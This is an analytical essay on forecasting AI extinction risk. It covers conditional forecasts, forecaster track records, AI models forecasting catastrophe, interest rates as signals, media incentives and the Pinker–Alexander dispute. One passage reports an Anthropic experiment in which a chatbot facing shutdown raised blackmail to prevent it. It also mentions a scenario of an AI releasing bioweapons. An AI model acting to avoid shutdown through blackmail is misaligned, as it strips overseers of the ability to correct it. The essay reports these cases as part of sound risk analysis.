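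*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) uses a more precise condition. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can run that test on each new model. Checking the risk itself takes far longer, because ten years without such an epidemic would be only about 1.13 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% as if it were 1.5%.

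Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such a forecast also doesn't isolate causes. A bad economy might bring the Democrats to power and then continue, so the economy could do worse after Democratic wins even if voting for Democrats did it no harm. If governments scrapped their safety rules, AI might advance faster and also become more dangerous. A forecaster could then rightly link fast progress to catastrophe even though the missing rules caused much of the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study whether AI forecasters can tell causes from correlations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

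### Track records

If extinction forecasts can't be scored, forecasters' accuracy on other questions is little help in deciding whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about unlikely events that then didn't happen, so doing well on them is weak evidence that someone can judge the chance of an unprecedented event.

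The superforecasters did badly on AI. On four measures of AI progress, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with the experts' 24.6%. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score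 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had scored 94% by September.

It doesn't follow that the superforecasters' catastrophe estimates are too low by a similar amount. Those estimates combine two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

This leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI. Todd's evidence is about the first factor. In the 2022 tournament, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and AI experts put it at 6%. Correcting a mistake about timing would therefore still leave the two groups far apart. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and Todd didn't score forecasts on either question.

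Todd's results should still worry superforecasters who gave a low figure because they thought AI wouldn't become very capable for decades, since they have lost much of their reason for it. The results do less to undermine a low figure based on the belief that people could always switch the AI off. Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected, so AI's capabilities can exceed expectations without its effects on the world exceeding them as much.

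The misses are also less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own early misses to a single uncertainty, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Some forecasts overestimated progress instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of around 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, where the result was nearer 80%. The superforecasters' bad record on timing doesn't refute their p(doom) figures, and for the same reason the company leaders' good record doesn't validate theirs.

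### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

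| Chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity | AIRO at launch | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5. The agreement among the three higher forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because OpenAI and Anthropic built all four models, and the models can find the same published forecasts online, including LEAP's.

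AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. Each model predicted the top score on the capabilities index for March 2027, then assumed a better-than-expected score, at the 75th percentile of its prediction. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The case for listening to these models is that they have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 one of them reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment, the company that runs a team of superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the study had compared AI with a fixed set of human forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts.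 Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. In a newer contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

AIRO, however, uses the models on questions where there is much less evidence of skill. The ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, while a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 is long-range and has little data behind it. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. He also calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", because the best human and AI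 forecasters have underestimated it year after year.

The most useful part of AIRO may be the reasons that come with its numbers. De Neufville points out that a probability alone is little help to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. People can check the models' sources and reasoning now, without waiting for 2050.

### Bets and interest rates

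People who bet lose money when they are wrong, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A contract that paid $1 if humanity died out would be worthless to its owner whether or not that happened, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is right, such profits come from contracts that pay out while the winner is alive.

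People can get around this by having the optimist give the pessimist $100 now, with the pessimist paying back a larger sum in four years if everyone is still here. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who puts extinction within that time at 10% would break even by repaying $111. But that is equivalent to a loan at 2.7% a year, and many people who have never thought about extinction would gladly borrow at that rate.

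Government bonds are also loans, on an enormous scale, and the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that their prices contain a forecast about AI. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it, g is expected economic growth, and σ is how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so lenders become scarcer and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, increasing expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

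Actual rates are nowhere near that. The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin gave it as 2.75% in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or the markets are badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better could make a lot of money. They explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that share prices would be a worse guide, because hopes of growth may raise them while fear of extinction lowers them.

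The argument works best against extreme views, such as near-certainty that AI will transform the economy or kill everyone within ten years. It is much less useful for testing ordinary p(doom) figures. In the formula, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate, and a 2% chance by 2050 adds less than a tenth of a point. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. That rise could easily include a point from fear of extinction, or none. He acknowledges that even 5% annual growth, which would be astounding, would also be hard to detect from interest rates.

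There is also very little evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of it, so they relied on research about individuals. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Disasters that people expect to survive are thought to lower rates, because people save more to prepare for them. Fear that AI would kill a tenth of humanity might therefore lower rates, while fear of extinction might raise them.

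Newer work casts doubt on whether faster growth would raise interest rates. A paper by Caleb Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. This suggests that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

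Andrews and Farboodi could rule out the explanation that only the perceived chance of extinction had changed. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that chance alone should move their prices in proportion, but they found that the ratio between the prices shifted. Several other explanations remain. For example, AI gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot, or make government debt look safer. In their simplest model, the average release would correspond to a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome", if that were the whole cause. But the model counts both human extinction and a world of unlimited plenty as extreme outcomes, so the fall in yields could mean that investors thought either one had become less likely.

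## What public debate about AI extinction rewards

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so none has become famous by proving accurate. Some forecasts and rebuttals have become famous partly because of what people click on, share, broadcast and pay for.

### From a post to a headline

Coxon's thread said little that was new. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. Coxon's thread had more effect than that letter, passing 100 million views within days, even though Coxon was a single junior researcher. This suggests that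 seniority and numbers don't decide how far a warning spreads. Lichtenberg suggests that luck played a part, because an accident of timing can be enough to start people copying one another's opinions.

The media then repeated the number more widely than the reasoning behind it. In The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), Brian Phillips complains that they quoted Hubinger's "more than 10%" as though it carried scientific weight, when Hubinger seemed to have plucked it from the air. Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that the figure was "not unreasonable", and Ball writes that the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Harford, describing what seems to be the same interview, reports that Hinton added "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Ball leaves out that remark, which undercuts the number, although he complains that broadcasters don't question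 such numbers. People drop hedges like this without meaning to mislead anyone, because the story is shorter and more dramatic without them.

Even people who object to repeating round numbers sometimes do it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses journalists of "parroting" such numbers without asking for evidence, but he gives Hubinger's figure as 10%, which is rounder than what Hubinger wrote.

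Phillips responded to the coverage with a joke article that enters AI doomsday scenarios in a bracket, the chart on which American sports fans predict the winner of a knockout tournament. He calls the bracket "the most scientific tool in existence". It is a good parody because a bracket always produces a winner, even if every entrant is wildly unlikely, so readers would learn nothing about the chance of any scenario. Scenarios also compete in a bracket even if they could happen together, such as an engineered pandemic and an AI that nobody can switch off.

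### Debates and audience votes

On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone between one in five and one in three, and Pinker considers most of the scenarios preposterous. Podcasters, debating societies and influencers immediately offered to host. Alexander wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that "Debate offers are to New Media what chum is to sharks". The offers kept coming after he pointed out that Pinker hadn't yet agreed.

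Pinker refused to debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", meaning that they entertain people without helping them find out what is true. He wrote that they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who bought tickets. In the only one he had taken part in, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he doesn't claim this shows it was right. Alexander had also wanted to bet on the audience's vote, and Pinker replied that people should bet on verifiable predictions.

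Alexander thinks AI may well kill everyone and Pinker finds the idea far-fetched, but they agree that live debates are bad for finding the truth. Alexander said he had proposed one because California doesn't allow duels, and because he wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

Voting for or against a motion is also a poor way to express a probability. Alexander puts extinction at 25%, so he expects humanity to survive and would have to vote with Pinker against the motion "AI will destroy humanity". If the motion were "AI could destroy humanity", a person who thought the chance was one in a million could vote with Alexander. Neither vote would reveal that Alexander and Pinker disagree about whether 25% is anywhere near right.

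The two men continued in writing, where each could quote the other exactly and take the arguments one at a time. Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), takes 52 minutes to read, far longer than any debate would have given him. But the exchange was still partly a contest. Pinker used Alexander's "Really? Really?" as his first heading, and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awarded points to each man in Rand's voice, docking Pinker half a point for needing fifty pages. Robbins also points out that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it, which a staged debate would probably have hidden.

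### What people click on and share

Experiments only partly support the common belief that fear sells. The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked, so differences in clicks came from the wording. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs et al., 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines.

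In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The commonest negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The 2.3% is a relative increase. On average 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word gives:

1.39% × 1.023 ≈ 1.42%

That is about three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline. The difference would matter to a large website, but it has little effect on any single reader.

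The researchers had preregistered a prediction that words expressing fear would increase clicks, but a higher share of such words slightly reduced them. Words expressing sadness increased clicks a little, those expressing anger had no clear effect, and moral language reduced clicks. "AI could kill all humans" is both negative and frightening, so these results don't show whether it would get more clicks than a calmer headline.

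Posts seem to be shared more when they contain words that express both a moral judgement and a feeling, such as "shameful". *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that each such word in tweets on contentious political topics went with about 20% more retweets. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages and found a smaller effect of 15%. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%. The effect multiplies, so at 12% per word, three such words would go with about 40% more shares (1.12³ ≈ 1.40).

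Fear and anger didn't attract clicks, although other studies had linked them to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest this may be because people click in private, whereas sharing a post shows others what they stand for. The same difference might explain why moral language was linked to fewer clicks but more shares. Sharing Coxon's accusation that two companies were "gambling with our lives" lets people show what they stand for in a way that sharing a technical account of why AI systems might resist correction does not.

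The sharing studies measured only a correlation, and tweets full of moral outrage may also differ from others in subject or author. The effect is also far too small to explain why Coxon drew a hundred times as many views as Sharma. If views rose in proportion to shares, and each moral-emotional word added 12%, Coxon would have needed about 41 more such words than Sharma. The pattern also varies by subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that in tweets about COVID-19 research, each positive emotional word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no detectable effect.

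There is less direct evidence about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that earlier research on AI news had mostly mapped its themes and tone, without engaging with AI risks or studying how political the debate about them had become. That study and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examine which risks the press covers, not which articles readers choose. Almost a quarter of the 7,983 American articles in the second study's sample came from three business publications, Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider.

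The most vivid example comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped, so Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. He says the video then got 10 million views. If he is right, it did far better once its title advertised a minor detail instead of the main finding. But this is one creator's recollection of one success, and no comparison group saw the old title at the same time, so YouTube's recommendations might have picked the video up anyway.

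An existing audience probably matters more than any word in a title. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million. Reaching people doesn't necessarily alarm them. Before Coxon's thread, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

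### Confident dismissal

A flat denial is as easy to headline as a flat warning. *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (Marcus, 2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned, gives a culprit and a motive in ten words. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Like "gambling with our lives", both are accusations that a reader can repeat without knowing anything about AI.

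Sceptics' caveats get lost too. Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast in November, and according to the episode description, he thinks the arguments for AI doom deserve much more scrutiny. Shermer (2026) titled the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. Someone who saw only that title might not guess that Pinker's first letter to Alexander appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real".

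Pinker also makes his opponents sound sillier than they are. He quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. A paragraph later, while discussing when extinction might come, he says that the scenario's most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". But the passage he quoted puts the killing in 2030, so 2027 must be the date of an earlier step. Pinker's version makes the forecast look almost refuted, whereas the alarmed readers who shortened Hubinger's deadline made his forecast scarier.

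Neither side loses much by being wrong. According to Alexander's letter, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger language models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two, and the next generation solved them. Pinker still gets invitations to talk about AI. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but Babson became famous by advertising the forecasts that came true.

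### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics of extinction talk make several charges. One is that companies make their products sound powerful by calling them deadly. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is doing now, as Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. A third is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out.

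The charges are older than Coxon's thread. In 2023 more than 350 AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, joined academics in a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, which she advises. She also told the news site Context that the industry risked having too much influence over attempts to regulate it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* says that official documents on AI risk from the US in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never mentioned societal collapse, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president was using the language of existential risk. ChatGPT came out in between, so officials may have changed their minds because the technology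 had changed.

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In Ball's version, no one has to be lying. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, and has done it so well that it now believes the myth itself.

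Alexander calls all the stories about corporate plots "clearly false" and gives three replies. His first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the survey discussed earlier, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI. The third of them, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. Alexander also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million.

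This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. But Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a few lines after saying that Hinton left Google to raise the alarm. The reply also doesn't address the claim that companies profit from the fear. Companies can profit from a fear that experts share, just as a sunscreen maker can advertise by warning about skin cancer.

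Alexander's second reply is that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had anything to sell. He cites a conversation from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, who didn't then work in the technology industry, discussed the danger of superintelligence with other people worried about it. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money.

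That history makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up the danger to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence of why a company publicises the danger now, or whether the publicity helps it. Sincerity also does little to answer the charge of regulatory capture. The head of an AI company may honestly believe that only careful companies should build powerful AI and that his is one of them, and ask for rules that happen to exclude his rivals.

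Alexander's last reply is that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb", and recent events support him. Within about two days of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a British MP had proposed banning some of it. A company that wanted to be left alone probably wouldn't choose this strategy. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one may not have hurt them much, since Seymour observes that the warnings haven't damaged business.

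Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. This is some evidence that if extinction talk helps to sell AI, the buyers are more likely to be investors and governments than ordinary consumers. The strong version of the charge requires that investors paid more because of the warnings, and nobody in this argument has shown that they did. None of the three replies refutes the weaker claim that companies can benefit from a fear they sincerely hold.

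### Money on both sides

Both camps have rich backers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI was a serious problem. More recently, the money has gone to popular media. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video makers on condition that 60% of their work during it was about AI's effects on society. Not everyone who takes the money shares the fear. ControlAI sponsored Green's programme, but he says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

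Two of the movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics can reasonably question those investments, and some people inside the movement worry about similar ties. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he thinks there is a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

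On the other side, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the company now backs groups that attack people for saying similar things. This looks more like competing companies using whichever argument suits them at the time than a single industry plan to promote fear of extinction.

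In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that people close to the industry drove much of the criticism that followed Coxon's thread. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traces many posts to accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and industry-linked political groups such as Leading the Future.

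Johnston openly sympathizes with the people giving the warnings. He concedes that they have plenty of well-funded groups of their own and that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry. His data show that people with a financial or political interest joined the backlash heavily, but he went looking for accounts that were pushing it, so the data can't show how much of it those people caused. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because a thread with more than 100 million views gave everyone who disagreed with it a reason to post in the same week, whether or not anyone was paying them.

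## Whether a poor debate is a reason to ignore the risk

After the headlines, the paid campaigns and the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander, a reader might well want to ignore the whole subject. The reasoning behind that has four steps:

1. The public arguments that AI could wipe out humanity are bad.
2. If the public arguments are bad, there are no better ones.
3. If nobody has a good argument that the risk is high, the risk is low.
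4. People can safely ignore a low risk of extinction.

If all four claims are true, people can ignore the risk of extinction from AI. Hardly anyone defends all of them, but it is easy to go from complaining about the debate to dismissing the danger without noticing the steps in between.

### How bad the public arguments are

Pinker was criticising these arguments long before Alexander challenged him. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Pinker as writing that people who worry about AI extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Cowen called this harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

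Long chains of reasoning are a real weakness. If an argument depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even when every step of an argument for AI extinction looks convincing, the argument probably fails somewhere. Reassuring arguments can have the same weakness. On Lex Fridman's podcast, Yann LeCun argued that the danger of AI-driven persuasion is manageable. He predicted that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the attacking AI, and that these assistants will block the attack as a spam filter blocks junk mail. His argument fails if either prediction is wrong.

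Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to split the arguments in Fridman's interviews into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions on all topics, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. This is less damning than it sounds, because people leave out premises they think are obvious, and both sides did it. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average against 5.47), which could mean that pessimists argued more thoroughly or that they had more to prove. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any premise was true.

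They did find that the disputes were about specific questions. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The two disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. That is a better debate than the one in the headlines, although guests on a long interview podcast have far more time to explain their views than most people who comment on AI.

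### What a speaker's motive shows

Many critics go straight from who is speaking to whether the claim is true, although companies can profit from advertising a real danger.

Harford retells a story about King Louis XI of France, who had decided to execute his astrologer and, as a joke, first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. He would have said this to save his life whether or not he believed it, so Louis learned nothing about when either of them would die. But the astrologer's motive didn't show that the prediction was false.

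A statement is evidence only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Take a reader who thinks AI extinction is 2% likely and then sees a post like Coxon's. The reader might guess that such a post had a 90% chance of appearing if AI is going to kill everyone, and a 60% chance if it isn't, since an industry with thousands of employees will probably include a few who expect disaster whatever the facts. The new probability is:

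(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03

So the reader moves from 2% to 3%. Someone with no expertise can reasonably give a single alarming post very little weight, especially since posting takes almost no effort and social networks mostly show people posts that have already spread. Ten more posts from people who have read one another add less evidence than ten independent posts would. But a reader who gives these posts no weight stays at 2% and has no reason to drop to zero.

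Surveys deserve more weight than viral posts because they avoid part of the problem by not selecting only the people whose posts went viral. According to Alexander, 72% of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey discussed earlier wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's warnings because it sells AI should be just as wary of LeCun's reassurance, since he runs an AI company. Johnston also found people with financial and political interests among those attacking the warnings.

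### Whether better arguments exist

The case for AI extinction risk is hard to state because its supporters have never agreed on one version. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of doing work that will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Their frustration is understandable, since whichever version they refute, someone can answer that the real argument is elsewhere. For the same reason, refuting the version presented on television does not refute the others. A sceptic who wants a fair debate could ask a particular opponent to choose one written version and stand by it.

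The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently looked for better versions of the arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes the dispute as a stack of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of as soon as they hear about the risk. The next contains the standard replies, the one above that contains the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections all came from the bottom layer.

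In January 2025 Gowers spent three hours recording a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted it would have any. The recording never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and had little to offer beyond beginners' arguments.

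Gowers looked at the subject again because of a colleague's decision rather than a debate. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up an institute and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He admits that he had been avoiding the subject, partly because he feared the answer would oblige him to act. When someone gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. His low expectations had come partly from reviews, so in this case an argument's public reception was a poor guide to its quality.

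Gowers still gives no p(doom) and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for beginners' reasons find out what the replies are. This request is modest and doesn't depend on the replies being right. Having practised answers to beginners' objections doesn't show that a field is right, since astrologers have them too. Gowers compares himself to climate deniers who repeat points that others answered long ago. But climate scientists can back their answers with measurements, while many of the replies about AI extinction concern machines that nobody has built.

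### When nobody knows what will happen

Someone could read the best versions of the arguments and still find no good reason to think the risk is high. In 2023, Cowen and Alexander debated whether that would mean the risk is low.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thought that people who reason about AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destroying things is easier than creating them, and a disaster is therefore easier to imagine than how everything might hold together. That might explain why some people overestimate the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger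 is.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defines the fallacy as saying that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what it was going to do, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

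He then tries to find a sound argument behind Cowen's position. One possible argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But the number of outcomes someone can list doesn't show how likely each one is. If it did, anyone could make the starship look safer by thinking of more harmless things the aliens might want, such as to trade with us, study us or convert us to their religion.

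Another is that a claim without evidence counts as false until somebody proves it. Alexander's counterexample comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people, because nobody had looked yet, and told the public there was no evidence that it did. A lack of evidence is informative when people have looked where they would expect to find some, or when similar claims usually turn out to be false. Alexander accepts, for example, that a drug with no evidence behind it probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't.

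The base rate again depends on the choice of reference class. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none of which wiped out humanity, for an extinction rate of 0%. He also counts about a dozen cases in which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, for a rate of 100%. The second figure is shaky because an older species can disappear by gradually evolving into a newer one, but Alexander uses it only to show that the choice of reference class needs defending.

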